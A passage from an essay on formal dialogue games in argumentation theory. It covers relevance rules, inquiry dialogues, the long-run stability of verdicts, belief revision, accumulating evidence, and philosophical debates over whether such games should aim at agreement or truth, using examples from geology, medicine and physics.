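Letting players return to earlier moves also lets them waste time. Suppose the Chemist had first relied on a cheap test strip, withdrawn that argument when challenged, and then brought in the laboratory result. The Critic could now argue that the strip had expired, which may be true but can't affect the outcome.

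Prakken's relevance rule forbids such moves. An attack is relevant only if it changes whether the opening move is in or out. A surrender is relevant only if an attack in the same place would have been relevant. Under a turn-taking rule, a player keeps speaking until they are winning, and then the other player must reply. In one turn, a player can make any number of relevant surrenders but at most one attack.

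The rule concerns only the structure of the dialogue, so it would allow Prakken's example, "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round". It is also too strict for most written debate. A referee who had found three flaws in a paper would have to send the first objection, wait for a reply, and send the second only if the reply succeeded. Prakken offers a weaker version in which an attack must either give the speaker a new way of winning or remove one of the other player's. The referee can then send all three objections together, and the author has to answer all of them to be winning again. The theorem about the winner holds under both versions, but the rule makes its condition harder to meet, because it may forbid an argument that the players need.

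Requiring players to keep their commitments consistent is another sensible-looking rule that can cause serious problems when combined with relevance. Prakken gives a symbolic example that fits the following case. A Geologist claims that a rock layer formed on the floor of a Devonian sea, since it is Devonian and marine.

1. The Critic asks why the layer is Devonian.
2. The Geologist answers that it contains trilobites, a group of extinct sea animals.
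3. The Critic asks for evidence of the trilobites.
4. The Geologist gives a different reason for the date: the layer contains thick volcanic ash from the Devonian.
5. The Critic argues that the layer is not marine, since it contains no trilobites.

The Geologist has a good reply. With that much ash falling, there would be no trilobites even on a sea floor, so their absence doesn't show that the layer formed on land. But the consistency rule forbids this reply, because it takes "there are no trilobites" as a premise and the Geologist is still committed to the opposite claim from step 2. The relevance rule forbids the Geologist from withdrawing that claim, because the date now depends on the ash and the withdrawal wouldn't affect who is winning. The Geologist therefore loses, although somebody with the same evidence who had never mentioned trilobites would have won.

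### When neither player has the argument

Prakken's theorem covers only information the players have brought up. Prakken says the framework may suit inquiry less well than disputes. In an inquiry, the players may each hold half of an argument.

Suppose a Fieldworker has found quartz with microscopic parallel bands in a round basin (*bands*), but doesn't know what the bands mean. A Theorist has never seen the quartz, but knows that such bands are a sign of a meteorite impact (if *bands*, then *impact*). They can argue that a meteorite made the basin only by combining what they know.

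In the inquiry protocol that Parsons and colleagues give, the opening player must offer a rule that leads to the claim. The other player then supplies the rule's condition, or another rule that leads to the condition, and so on. If the Theorist opens, this works:

1. The Theorist asserts "if *bands*, then *impact*".
2. The Fieldworker accepts this.
3. The Fieldworker asserts *bands*.
4. Both players now have an acceptable argument for *impact*, and they accept it.

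If the Fieldworker opens, the dialogue fails immediately. The Fieldworker knows no useful rule that leads to *impact*, so they can only say "I can't answer", which ends the dialogue. The players have the same knowledge in both cases, and the result depends on who went first.

Black and Hunter, in *An Inquiry Dialogue System*, criticise the protocol because it misses arguments that the players could have built together. In their own system, players can open a dialogue, assert an argument, or close a dialogue. A dialogue ends only when both players close it in consecutive moves, so one player can't end it while the other still has something to add.

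The players can open two kinds of dialogue. In a warrant inquiry, they collect the arguments that bear on a claim. In an argument inquiry, they look for arguments for a rule's conditions. They can open an argument inquiry inside a warrant inquiry or inside another argument inquiry.

These rules alone would not guarantee much, because closing is always legal and two lazy players could close at once. Black and Hunter therefore add a strategy that selects exactly one move at each turn:

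- If the player can build a legal argument from their own beliefs and the other player's commitment store, they assert it.
- If not, and they believe a rule that could lead to a relevant argument, they open an argument inquiry about it.
- If they can do neither, they close the current dialogue.

If several arguments or rules qualify, a fixed numbering decides between them. With this strategy, the Fieldworker can safely go first:

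| Turn | Player | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fieldworker | Opens a warrant inquiry about *impact* |
| 2 | Theorist | Opens an argument inquiry about "if *bands*, then *impact*" |
| 3 | Fieldworker | Asserts *bands* |
| 4 | Theorist | Asserts *impact*, using *bands* and the rule |
| 5 | Fieldworker | Closes the argument inquiry |
| 6 | Theorist | Closes the argument inquiry |
| 7 | Fieldworker | Closes the warrant inquiry |
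| 8 | Theorist | Closes the warrant inquiry |

At turn 2 the Theorist can't yet argue for *impact*, but opens an inquiry about the rule, from which the Fieldworker learns that *bands* would be useful.

The players also have to look for objections. In Black and Hunter's medical example, which is not meant as medical advice, one agent holds the record of a pregnant patient whose breast pain doesn't follow a monthly cycle. The other agent represents a breast surgeon and has a rule that such pain calls for a mammogram, but also a more trusted rule that pregnant patients should not have one. The agents first build the argument for a mammogram together. Then the surgeon's agent opens an inquiry about the pregnancy rule, the other agent supplies the fact that the patient is pregnant, and the resulting argument defeats the first one. The dialogue ends after 17 moves without a warranted argument for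 the mammogram.

### What Black and Hunter guarantee

Black and Hunter compare each result with what a single reasoner who held both players' beliefs would conclude. An argument inquiry is sound if this reasoner could build every argument it produces, and complete if it produces every such argument for the propositions in question. A warrant inquiry is sound and complete if the players reach the reasoner's verdict on the argument they are examining. They proved that all dialogues under their strategy are sound and complete.

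The proof of soundness relies on the players asserting only what they can build from their own beliefs and what the other has said, so the commitment stores contain only what at least one player believed. The proof of completeness relies on a player closing a dialogue only when they have nothing left to assert and no inquiry left to open, so no relevant argument is missing at the end. The dialogue must end because the players have finitely many beliefs and may not repeat assertions or reopen inquiries.

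The players could get the same result by sharing all their beliefs at the start. Black and Hunter object that some of the beliefs may be private, as in medicine, and that there may be too many to send.

The guarantee assumes two cooperative players who neither lie nor withhold anything, and who agree about how far to trust each belief. Black and Hunter point out that combining everyone's beliefs isn't always the right ideal. If a medical student and a consultant discuss a diagnosis, it may be better to aim for whatever the consultant would conclude alone.

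The verdict in a warrant inquiry concerns only the first argument that somebody asserts for the claim. Suppose the Fieldworker and the Theorist also have an argument for *impact* from melted rock in the basin. If they assert the argument from quartz first and then learn that somebody brought the quartz from another site, the dialogue ends without a warranted argument, even if nothing is wrong with the argument from melted rock. If they had asserted that argument first, they would have found a warrant for the same claim. The order can depend on the arbitrary numbering, so the players' knowledge doesn't entirely determine whether they find support for a claim. The obvious repair is to examine every argument for the claim separately.

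Black and Hunter remark that their warrant inquiries look very similar to Prakken's persuasion dialogues and differ mainly in how the players choose among legal moves. A persuader may keep quiet about the origin of the quartz, while an inquirer following the strategy has to mention it. So for a debate to be complete, at least some participants have to volunteer what they know, including facts that hurt their own side, because rules of procedure can't ensure completeness by themselves.

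### Will the verdict last?

Even a complete dialogue covers only what the participants know at the time. McBurney and Parsons therefore ask how likely a verdict in the Agora is to last. A claim may gain and lose the label Accepted several times. If these changes eventually stop, the claim's long-run status is whether it is Accepted from then on.

Suppose that a claim is Accepted at some time *s*, and that two conditions hold:

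- The participants have already made every argument that their initial information allows.
- The probability that any participant learns something new and relevant after *s* is at most *e*.

Then the probability that the claim's long-run status is Accepted is at least 1 − *e*. If nobody learns anything new, nobody has a new argument to make and the label can't change, and the probability of new information is at most *e*. *e* must bound this probability for claims accepted by time *s*, because an accepted claim may attract more research than others.

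If *e* is 5%, the probability that the claim stays accepted in the long run is at least 95%. If *e* is 30%, this lower bound drops to 70%, though the true probability may be much higher because new information often leaves a verdict unchanged. For example, if only one relevant discovery in five would overturn the claim, the probability is about 94%.

However, *e* covers the whole future. Suppose the chance of relevant new information is only 2% in any year, independently of other years. The chance that some arrives is then about 18% over ten years and 64% over fifty. As the period grows, this chance approaches 100% and the guarantee approaches zero. In an active field, where new studies appear every year, the theorem guarantees almost nothing about the long run. It is more useful for a question that people have nearly stopped investigating, or for a decision that has to hold for only a few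 years.

McBurney and Parsons grant in a footnote that nobody can ever know *e*, but reply that participants are often willing to estimate it. They point out that scientists often estimate the chance that new information will overturn an established theory. But that is an estimate of how likely the verdict is to change, which is what the theorem was supposed to provide, so a scientist who can estimate this directly doesn't need the theorem.

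McBurney and Parsons compare the result to a standard statistical test, which also limits the probability of a mistaken inference. The comparison is only partly fair, because a statistician who draws a random sample can calculate the limit from the sampling procedure, and no such procedure produces *e*. A regulator could count how many chemicals in past cases became the subject of relevant new studies after a ruling. This would be better than a guess, but it would still assume that future research will resemble past research.

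The condition about initial arguments is also hard to check. The Critic who overlooked the numbers on the bottles had all the necessary information but missed the argument. The log file, by contrast, counts as new information as long as no participant had seen it, even though it existed from the start. So *e* has to allow for existing facts that participants have yet to notice, as well as for future experiments.

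McBurney and Parsons show that two debates reach the same long-run verdict if they start with the same assumptions and inference rules, the participants in each eventually make every possible argument, and no new information arrives. The order of the arguments makes no difference, because the labels depend only on which arguments people have made. If the probability that new information arrives is at most 5% in one debate and at most 10% in the other, the verdicts still agree with a probability of at least 85%.

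McBurney and Parsons also proved that the latest verdict is at least as good a guide to the long run as any combination of earlier verdicts. On this model, a claim that has been Accepted for fifty years is no safer than one Accepted yesterday, if *e* is the same for both. A long record matters only if it is a reason to think that *e* is small. Rescher, by contrast, holds that a method's past success earns a presumption in its favour.

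A claim can be Accepted without being a good one. If nobody adds anything to the dispute over the well, the Chemist's claim will stay Accepted forever. The proof would also work for a better test, such as the method of rounds, as long as the verdict depended only on the arguments people had made.

### What the players believe afterwards

When a dialogue ends, the stores show what each player has said, and a player may leave believing exactly what they believed before. Parsons and Sklar, in *How agents alter their beliefs after an argumentation-based dialogue*, compare four rules for updating private beliefs:

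| Rule | What the player does after the dialogue |
|---|---|
| Trusting | Adds everything the other player asserted |
| Premises only | Adds the premises of arguments that have become acceptable |
| Conclusions | Adds the conclusions of arguments that have become acceptable |
| Replacement | Replaces a belief with its negation if the negation is now acceptable |

They prefer the conclusions rule because it adds exactly the propositions that the dialogue made acceptable. The trusting rule can add claims that the player had good reason to reject. The premises rule can leave out the conclusion the players were arguing about. The replacement rule does nothing for a player who had no view on a question and has just learned the answer.

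Parsons and Sklar measure how close two players are by dividing the number of beliefs they share by the number of distinct beliefs they hold between them. Suppose the Theorist had known both *bands* and the rule, and the Fieldworker had known only *bands*. They would share one belief out of two, for a score of 0.5. After the Theorist explains the argument, the Fieldworker adds the rule and *impact*. They now share two beliefs out of three, so the score rises to about 0.67. It doesn't reach 1 because the Theorist has never listed *impact* as a separate belief, although it follows from the other two.

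Whether repeated dialogues bring players closer to agreement depends on what they may do when they disagree. In one version of the protocol, a player immediately rejects any claim they don't already find acceptable. If each player has already added every conclusion they can acceptably draw, repeating such dialogues will not increase their agreement. The hearer never states their objection, so a speaker who has a perfect answer to it never gets to give it.

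In what Parsons and Sklar call an "open mouth" dialogue, a player has to ask for reasons or argue for the opposite before rejecting a claim. Both players then reach the same verdict on whether the claim is acceptable, but that verdict may be that neither the claim nor its negation is acceptable. Suppose two biologists hold equally trusted beliefs, one implying that a fish belongs to a new species and the other implying that it doesn't. Once they have explained their reasons, each belief blocks the other, and neither biologist has an acceptable argument. Under the conclusions rule, both then keep their original beliefs and add nothing to them, an outcome Parsons and Sklar call deadlock.

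Parsons and Sklar conclude that the players' beliefs will converge completely if they never reach deadlock and hold open-mouth dialogues on one new subject after another. This seems too strong, because the conclusions rule only adds beliefs. Suppose one biologist weakly believes that the fish is new, and the other has better evidence that it isn't. The first biologist becomes convinced and adds "not new", but the rule doesn't remove "new". The second biologist will never accept "new", so the two lists can't become identical. Parsons and Sklar mention removing beliefs as a topic for later work, and complete convergence seems to need it.

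A player can also argue for something they privately think is false. Parsons and Sklar count a liar as caught when they have to assert both a proposition and its negation in the same dialogue, and show that the chance of being caught approaches certainty as open-mouth dialogues continue. A 1% chance in each dialogue becomes a chance of about 63% over a hundred dialogues. The calculation assumes that the risk never falls to zero, so a liar who learns to avoid the subject may never get caught.

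## What in scientific debate can these games not represent?

Between 1959 and 1988, doctors ran 33 trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, on patients who had just had heart attacks. Most of the trials were too small to settle anything. In 1992 Joseph Lau and colleagues pooled them in order of date and found that the first eight, with 2,432 patients in all, had shown by 1973 that the drug saved lives.

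The games described so far have no good way to represent the combined evidence from such trials. In the game of Amgoud and colleagues, a weak argument can't defeat a stronger one, no matter how many other weak arguments support the same conclusion. In the Risk Agora, the number of arguments on each side doesn't affect the verdict.

Suppose five independent trials each give a result that is twice as likely if a drug works as if it doesn't. If the odds were even at first, they are now 32 to 1 that the drug works, a probability of 97%. Then a larger trial gives a result that is ten times as likely if the drug doesn't work. The odds fall to 3.2 to 1, or 76%, which still favours the drug. A game that ranks the large trial above each of the small ones rejects the claim that the drug works, which would be right with only two small trials but is wrong with five.

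Putting all five trials into one argument doesn't help if the logic is deductive. *Rigorous Deductive Argumentation for Socially Relevant Issues* (2015) explains that a deductive argument from n reasons has n + 1 premises, the last being that the reasons together imply the conclusion. Refuting any one premise defeats the whole argument, so a critic would only need to find a mistake in one small trial, even though the other four still give odds of 16 to 1 without counting the large one.

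### Letting arguments accumulate

Some newer systems let several arguments defeat a target that none of them could defeat alone. *Admissibility in Strength-based Argumentation* (2022) gives every argument a numerical strength. A group of arguments G that attack the same argument *a* defeats it if

combined strength of G ≥ strength of *a*

Suppose three small trials have a strength of 2 each and the large trial has a strength of 5. If strengths are added, the small trials defeat the large one 6 to 5. If the group is only as strong as its strongest member, it loses 5 to 2. Someone has to supply both the numbers and the rule for combining them.

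*On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation* (2018) counts arguments instead of assigning them strengths. An argument ranks higher if two counterattacks answer each attack on it than if only one does. But two papers about the same experiment would count as two arguments unless somebody noticed the overlap.

Oren, Norman and Preece (2007), in *Subjective Logic and Arguing with Evidence*, built accumulation into a dialogue game. They took three principles from Prakken:

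- Reasons can be weaker together than apart. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go running, but some runners enjoy the combination.
- The combined argument replaces its parts, so that no evidence counts twice.
- A flawed reason can't contribute.

In their game, an opinion about a claim consists of three numbers that add up to 1: belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. Two independent opinions combine like this:

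b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / k

d = (d₁u₂ + d₂u₁) / k

u = u₁u₂ / k

where k = u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂. If every study of a drug gives the same weak opinion, the totals are:

| Studies | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Uncertainty shrinks as studies accumulate, but belief stays at four times disbelief and so can never exceed 0.8. This fixed ratio makes sense for estimating a proportion, such as the share of patients who benefit, but not for answering a yes-or-no question. There, agreement among many moderately reliable tests should eventually bring near certainty, as it did in the calculation with odds. Oren and colleagues let the designer replace the formula where it doesn't fit.

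The formula also requires a value for how far to trust each source. If a reader's belief that a laboratory is reliable is 0.5, the laboratory's belief of 0.40 counts as only 0.20, and most of the rest becomes uncertainty. The sources must also be independent. If three studies used the same faulty instrument, the confidence in the third row of the table is much too high.

### Probabilities for arguments and attacks

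Probabilistic argumentation attaches probabilities to the arguments themselves. Polberg, Hunter and Thimm (2017), in *Belief in Attacks in Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation*, compare two versions, one of which, the constellations approach, represents uncertainty about which arguments and attacks are present. Their numerical example uses abstract arguments A and B, but B could be an argument from laboratory samples, and A an argument that the laboratory contaminated a batch. A would attack B only if B relies on that batch, which may be uncertain.

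| What is present | Probability | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, and A attacks B | 0.09 | A |
| A and B, with no attack | 0.81 | A and B |
| Only A | 0.01 | A |
| Only B | 0.09 | B |

The probability that B is acceptable is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. A designer could use the same method for many weak arguments by calculating the chance that at least one survives. If there are five independent arguments and each has an even chance of surviving, the result is 97%. But that isn't the probability that their conclusion is true, since a false claim can also have a surviving argument.

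In the epistemic approach, every argument and attack stays in place, and a reader assigns each a degree of belief. Under one of the conditions that Polberg and colleagues discuss, if a reader's belief in an argument and in its attack on a second argument are both above 0.5, their belief in the second argument must be 0.5 or lower. A reader can also believe an argument but doubt its attack. In the drug trial, a reader could be sure that the nurses knew who was on the drug but doubt that this matters, because a machine took the readings.

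Both approaches need a lot of input. Ten arguments form 1,024 possible sets, so a full distribution over them takes 1,023 numbers, before anyone considers the attacks. Hunter and Liu (2010), in *A survey of formalisms for representing and reasoning with scientific knowledge*, call the need for a full distribution one of the key drawbacks of reasoning with probabilities. Bayesian networks reduce it by assuming that some things are independent. In their example, smoking affects a disease and the disease affects a symptom:

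P(smokes, disease, symptom) = P(symptom | disease) × P(disease | smokes) × P(smokes)

This takes five numbers instead of seven, and the difference grows quickly with more variables. But the assumption can be false. If the symptom is a cough, smoking may cause it even in someone who doesn't have the disease.

Statistical evidence also includes the size of effects, which a list of arguments for and against leaves out. Hunter and Liu describe a test in which Williams and Hunter turned the main findings of 39 clinical trials on breast cancer into 68 defeasible rules, and compared the resulting arguments with a guideline from the US National Cancer Institute. When a treatment had mixed effects, as most do, the system often failed to identify them correctly. The drug in question, tamoxifen, makes breast cancer less likely to return but increases the risk of cancer in the lining of the womb. A patient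 wants to know how much each risk changes, and having one argument on each side doesn't show that.

The most practical answer is probably to let statisticians weigh and pool the trials. The players can then use the pooled estimate as a premise and argue about how the statisticians got it. For example, they could argue about how the statisticians handled a report that omits the standard error of its result. Analysts commonly either drop such a trial or borrow the standard error from a similar one, and Hunter and Liu point out that both options have drawbacks.

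### Results that nobody has yet

Most of the games start with players who already have all their information, so they can't represent discoveries made during a debate. In the late nineteenth century, many geologists thought that mountains formed because the Earth was cooling and therefore shrinking. Physicists working on uranium discovered radioactivity in 1896, and within about ten years they had found radioactive material, which gives off heat, in ordinary rocks. This undermined the argument from cooling. A dialogue between two geologists in 1890 could have been complete by Black and Hunter's standard and still missed this objection.

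The game by Oren and colleagues lets players obtain new evidence from "sensors", which can be instruments, witnesses or any other source of information about the world. Each sensor has a reliability, and players may have to pay a fee to consult it. On each turn, a player can present arguments and consult sensors, and the results go into the public record. In their example, a steel supplier and a concrete supplier argue about what a bridge needs, and pay to find out whether the ground is sand or rock.

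Consulting sensors works well for a planned experiment. But the designer has to list the sensors and what each can report on, and nobody in 1890 could have listed a test for radioactive heat. Players also may not query the same sensor twice about the same thing, which rules out repeating a measurement. And in the simple strategy that Oren and colleagues describe, a player consults a sensor only if doing so seems likely to serve its goal, so a test that both sides would rather avoid may never happen.

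### Choosing between whole theories

By the 1920s, geologists were comparing the theory that the Earth was shrinking with Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. In *Abstract Argumentation and Explanation Applied to Scientific Debates*, Šešelja and Straßer (2013) use a simplified version of this debate with three facts to explain: similar fossils on different continents, mountain chains, and traces of ancient glaciers on the southern continents.

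| | Contraction | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Fossils | Species crossed land bridges that later sank | The continents were once joined |
| Mountains | The crust buckled as the Earth shrank | The front edges of moving continents folded |
| Glaciers | No explanation | The southern continents were once elsewhere |
| Main objections | Radioactive heat means too little cooling; without cooling, nothing explains the shrinking; without shrinking, nothing explains how the land bridges disappeared | Continents can't plough through the dense seafloor |

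Both theories fail the usual test, which requires a set of arguments to answer every attack on it. The only maximal set that passes consists of the four objections. A geologist who accepted only those arguments would have some good criticisms but no explanation.

Šešelja and Straßer add a list of facts to explain and a record of which arguments explain them. They also record which arguments are incompatible. This differs from an attack, because proposing another explanation for mountains isn't an objection to the first one. They then select arguments in steps:

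1. Keep the sets of arguments that contain no attacks or incompatibilities.
2. Of these, keep the sets that explain the most.
3. Of these, keep the sets with the fewest unanswered attacks.
4. Of these, keep the largest.

The result is the drift theory and the three objections to contraction, even though the objection about the seafloor is still unanswered. If step 3 came first and required an answer to every attack, neither theory would survive. Šešelja and Straßer suggest the lenient order for deciding which theories are worth pursuing, and think a stricter one may suit decisions about which to accept. This distinction fits the case well, since drift deserved more work in the 1920s, and geologists had good reason to accept it in the 1960s, when they found that continents move as parts of larger plates and don't have to plough through anything.

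The method requires both sides to agree on the facts that need explaining. It is also easiest to apply when one theory explains everything its rival does and more. If contraction had explained one fact that drift could not, neither would have explained more in this sense. Counting facts would usually produce a winner, but it treats them all as equally important, and a theorist can improve the count by splitting one fact into several. Counting objections has the same problems. Šešelja and Straßer recognise that some attacks are more serious than others and suggest weights for explanation and defence, but somebody has to set those weights, as in Pera's model.

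### One word for two quantities

In the 1680s Gottfried Leibniz attacked the followers of Descartes over how to measure the "force" of a moving body. They multiplied its mass by its speed, while Leibniz multiplied its mass by the square of its speed. The claim that doubling a body's speed doubles its force is true of the first quantity but false of the second, which quadruples. If the two sides disputed this claim in a dialogue game, their positions would count as contradictory and one side would be expected to give in, although each was right about the quantity it had in mind.

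Agreement can be just as misleading. Both sides held that the total force in the world never changes, but they meant different things by it. Their commitment stores would still contain the same sentence, and any player could use it as a shared premise.

Christoph Lumer, a philosopher at the University of Siena, has a dialogue game with a move for criticising language. *Rules for Epistemically Oriented Argumentative Dialogues* (Lumer 2024) proposes extending it so that an opponent can object that a thesis is unclear, ambiguous, extremely vague or meaningless. The players could then replace an ambiguous term such as "force" with two terms. Computer scientists do something similar with ontologies, which are formal vocabularies that define terms by their relations to one another. Hunter and Liu describe methods for matching terms in one ontology to the right terms in another, and mention a system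 in which programs argue about which alignment to choose.

Separating the terms would have ended only part of the debate over force. The two sides also disagreed about which quantity stays the same when bodies collide, and experiments could help with that. Separation also requires that someone notice the ambiguity and that both sides define their terms in words the other accepts, which is harder when the definitions depend on the contested theories. *A Role For Dialectic In Science Studies* allows for this difficulty by using a classification from the philosopher Marcelo Dascal. In a "discussion" the sides share their norms and only need to correct an error. In a "controversy" they are further apart but still share enough to argue from. In a "dispute" their commitments are too far apart for any resolution. A dialogue game can represent discussions and often controversies, but it can do little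 more with a dispute than record that neither side gave in.

### Rank, silence and slow replies

In January 1935 Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, aged 24, told the Royal Astronomical Society that a white dwarf star above a certain mass could not support its own weight. Arthur Eddington, then one of the most famous astronomers in the world, spoke next and ridiculed the idea. Chandrasekhar asked leading physicists for support. Several, including Wolfgang Pauli, agreed with him privately but would not say so in public. After a few years Chandrasekhar moved on to other subjects. He was right that white dwarfs have a maximum mass.

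In most of the games, both sides have similar rights and a claim counts the same whoever makes it, so readers could not tell from a transcript why Eddington's objection carried so much weight. One could represent a speaker's standing by rating their reliability, as Oren and colleagues do for sensors. Eddington had an excellent record, so this would have described the audience's reaction fairly well, but it would also have made the verdict worse.

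The games also can't show that Pauli, an expert, had seen Eddington's mistake and kept quiet. Mackenzie's rule that silence means consent would commit Pauli to both Chandrasekhar's claim and Eddington's denial of it. Under the rule of Amgoud and colleagues, players must accept claims explicitly, so Pauli would be committed to neither.

Published debates are also hard to represent. A journal article may contain a dozen moves, and the reply may appear ten years later and come from somebody else. *A Role For Dialectic In Science Studies* discusses an argument by the philosopher György Márkus that the language of modern journals is too standardised and impersonal for this kind of analysis. Authors still answer opponents, but the dialogue is implicit. Older letters, such as Isaac Newton's exchange with the critic Anthony Lucas, and informal conversations in laboratories are easier to analyse.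 A game without turns, such as the Agora, can handle the delays. But without a deadline, nobody can tell whether an unanswered objection has defeated a claim or people just haven't answered it yet.

### Lumer's objection

A better way to record silence would not settle what the players are trying to achieve. Walton and Krabbe's persuasion games develop ideas from pragma-dialectics, Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst's theory of discussion, whose stated aim is to resolve a difference of opinion. In *Pragma-Dialectics And The Function Of Argumentation*, Lumer (2006) argues that this is the wrong aim.

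According to Lumer, disagreement matters mainly because when two people contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, and acting on a false belief tends to go badly. But they can end the disagreement without removing the error, by both settling on the false view. The person who was right may also remain isolated, and Lumer gives Galileo and the logician Gottlob Frege as examples.

If agreement were the goal, argument might not be the best way to reach it. Lumer repeats a caricature by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a mediator secretly works out which side gives in more easily and then pressures it. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst would reject this method, since they require players to give reasons and draw valid inferences. Lumer agrees with those requirements but points out that the aim of ending disagreement doesn't explain them. They make sense if the aim is a justified consensus,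 in which both sides share a conclusion and good reasons for it.

Lumer applies the same criticism to the rules of inference, which the players in pragma-dialectics choose by agreement. Two players could agree to use the gambler's fallacy, on which a coin that has landed heads five times in a row is due to land tails, but their agreement wouldn't make tails more likely.

In the 2024 paper, Lumer extends the objection to Walton and Krabbe's games. Each player tries to win, and a player who concedes an argument's premises and their link to the conclusion automatically concedes the conclusion. A proponent can therefore win without changing anyone's mind. The win may reflect skill at collecting concessions, and it gives other people little reason to believe the claim.

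### Rules for finding the truth

Lumer published an alternative game called Disputation in 1988 and presented it again in 2024. It has 30 types of move, and it ends when both players share a thesis and a justification for it, after each has had a full chance to criticise. Three duties set it apart:

- **Truthfulness.** Players may assert only what they believe.
- **Commenting.** Players must say what they think of each other's claims. If they know of a flaw or a better argument, they must mention it, even when it hurts their own side. If they find a claim true and well justified, they must agree.
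- **Justification.** Players must give reasons when the other player asks, and only then, which saves time.

Together, the rules forbid familiar tactics such as raising an objection you already know how to answer just to wear the other side out, or continuing to demand reasons for an argument you find convincing. Under these rules, Pauli would have had to tell Eddington that Chandrasekhar was right.

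Rules that make players share what they know have to refer to beliefs. A rule such as "if someone challenges *p*, argue for *p*" can't make players do this. "Assert *p* if *p* is true" would, but nobody can follow it reliably. Lumer concludes that the rules should require players to contribute what they believe and know.

The drawback is that nobody can check from a transcript whether a player has kept to the rules, and being able to check this was the main advantage of recording commitments. Lumer now wants every move to imply that the speaker is following the rules, so that the other player can challenge this and start a side discussion. That would help with obvious violations but wouldn't reveal a flaw that a player had noticed and not mentioned.

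Lumer allows scientists to defend conjectures they only half believe without violating truthfulness. Players who have no firm view can tentatively put forward a weakly justified thesis and examine it together.

### The reply from Amsterdam

In *A Reaction to Critique from the Epistemological Sidelines*, Garssen (2023) answers the philosopher Harvey Siegel, who has made similar objections since the early 1990s. Garssen says that pragma-dialectics follows Popper in testing whether a claim can stand up to criticism, and was never meant to show that the claim is true or justified. Passing the test shows only that the claim has survived the objections people raised.

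Garssen also denies that every agreement resolves a difference of opinion. If both players overlook a bad inference, they have reached only a "quasi-resolution". Usually somebody discovers the mistake later, or an outsider points it out. As for false premises, Garssen replies that no theory of argument has criteria for identifying true beliefs infallibly. Players often have to ask experts in the relevant field.

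This is a good defence against the charge of certifying false claims, because a game presented only as a test isn't refuted when a false claim passes it. Defenders of persuasion games can add that players who want to win have a strong reason to look for objections, whereas two cooperative players who already agree may not look very hard.

But the defence concedes a lot. Siegel and Biro had already argued in *The pragma-dialectician's dilemma* (2010) that a conclusion can be reasonable by the rules of the game and still be plainly unreasonable given the evidence, and that an earlier reply by Garssen and Jan Albert van Laar in effect conceded this. The idea of a quasi-resolution also helps Lumer's case, since it relies on a standard for inferences that both players can fail to meet even when they agree. And surviving a test means little unless we know how hard the test was. If only one inattentive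 referee has checked a claim about streptokinase, the claim may still have survived every objection raised against it. We need to know who was looking for flaws and what data they had, and the commitment stores don't record either. Siegel has since replied to both Garssen and Lumer in *Arguing About Arguing With Arguments* (2024).

### Bad descriptions and bad ideals

Siegel, Lumer and Garssen all assume that there should be rules for good argument. Some sociologists of science object to using such rules to explain what scientists do. *A Role For Dialectic In Science Studies* describes David Bloor's Strong Programme, in which sociologists explain rational and irrational beliefs by the same kinds of cause. The norms of good argument are among the things they want to explain, so using those norms in the explanation would be circular. On this view, we can't explain why geologists accepted continental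 drift by saying that the arguments for it had improved.

The philosopher Larry Laudan replied that arguments can be causes too. If geologists had good reasons for accepting continental drift before they accepted it, those reasons may be part of why they did. This seems right, but it has to be shown in each case, and a dialogue game can't show it because it records what people said, not what moved them. *A Role For Dialectic In Science Studies* also defends the norms as an ideal that analysts draw from scientific practice and revise when they find reason to in that practice. Scientists themselves distinguish between reasoned and opportunistic discussions, so a description that ignores the distinction leaves out something they care about.

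A game can therefore describe science badly and still be a good ideal. The weight given to Eddington's rank is no argument against a rule that gives both speakers equal rights. If anything, the rule helps to explain what went wrong. The streptokinase trials are a more serious problem, because honest players with unlimited patience could follow the rules about ranking perfectly and still reject a drug that saves lives. The rules themselves need to change in this case, and also in the dispute about force, where even perfect players would go on contradicting each other without a move for pointing out ambiguity.

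Lumer's duties raise a further difficulty, because a rule that is good when everybody follows it can be bad advice when only some people do. A scientist who volunteers every weakness to a rival who admits none may lose the debate despite having the better theory. Lumer acknowledges that disclosure depends on trust, and proposes that players break off a disputation if the other side won't cooperate. Two colleagues in a seminar can do that fairly easily, but it is harder for a scientist whose uncooperative opponent is also refereeing their papers.

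## What have programs and simulations based on these games shown?

Researchers have turned dialogue games into software, had people argue with or through the software, and simulated communities whose members exchange arguments. They were looking for evidence of whether people would keep to a game's rules and what would happen if a whole community argued this way. Proofs can't answer either question because they show only what follows from the rules. Only some of the simulations are about science, and most of those don't use commitment stores.

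### Games as software

Programming a game forces its designer to settle details that a description on paper can leave vague, such as whose turn it is. In *Applications of Argumentation-based dialogues*, Xydis, Castagna and colleagues review the programs that have resulted from this work. One, the Dialogue Game Execution Platform, runs games written in an extended version of the language that Wells and Reed designed. At each turn it sends the players a list of every legal move. It has no complete strategy for software players, so they pick a move at random.

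The Dutch police website has a program that takes reports of online trade fraud through dialogues that follow the pattern of Black and Hunter's inquiries. The program extracts observations from the citizen's description and combines them with rules about fraud to build arguments for and against the claim that the case is fraud. It then asks questions until the claim is stable, meaning that nothing the citizen could add would change whether the claim is acceptable. For example, if the rules require that the buyer has paid for a case to be fraud, the program can stop once the citizen reports that they haven't paid, because no answer about the parcel would matter.

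This is a better reason to stop than a turn limit, and unlike McBurney and Parsons's theorem, it doesn't depend on a guess about future discoveries. But it works only because the designers can list in advance every relevant thing a citizen might report, which is seldom possible in science.

Another program uses Black and Hunter's system to help inexperienced doctors diagnose dementia. The doctor suggests a diagnosis, and the program checks it against an expert's rules and points out missing or inconsistent information. Its designers left testing in clinical practice for later.

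The Execution Platform can check commitment stores to decide which moves are legal, and other programs take premises from them to build new arguments. In *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025), the stores also determine the outcome. When all the experts have agreed to end the dialogue, everything in their stores that doesn't conflict becomes the group's shared position. This brings back Mackenzie's rule that silence means consent, except that here everyone has to agree to stop. None of the trials that Xydis and colleagues describe compares a program that has a store with the same program without one, so they don't show whether the stores improved anything.

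### People arguing with programs

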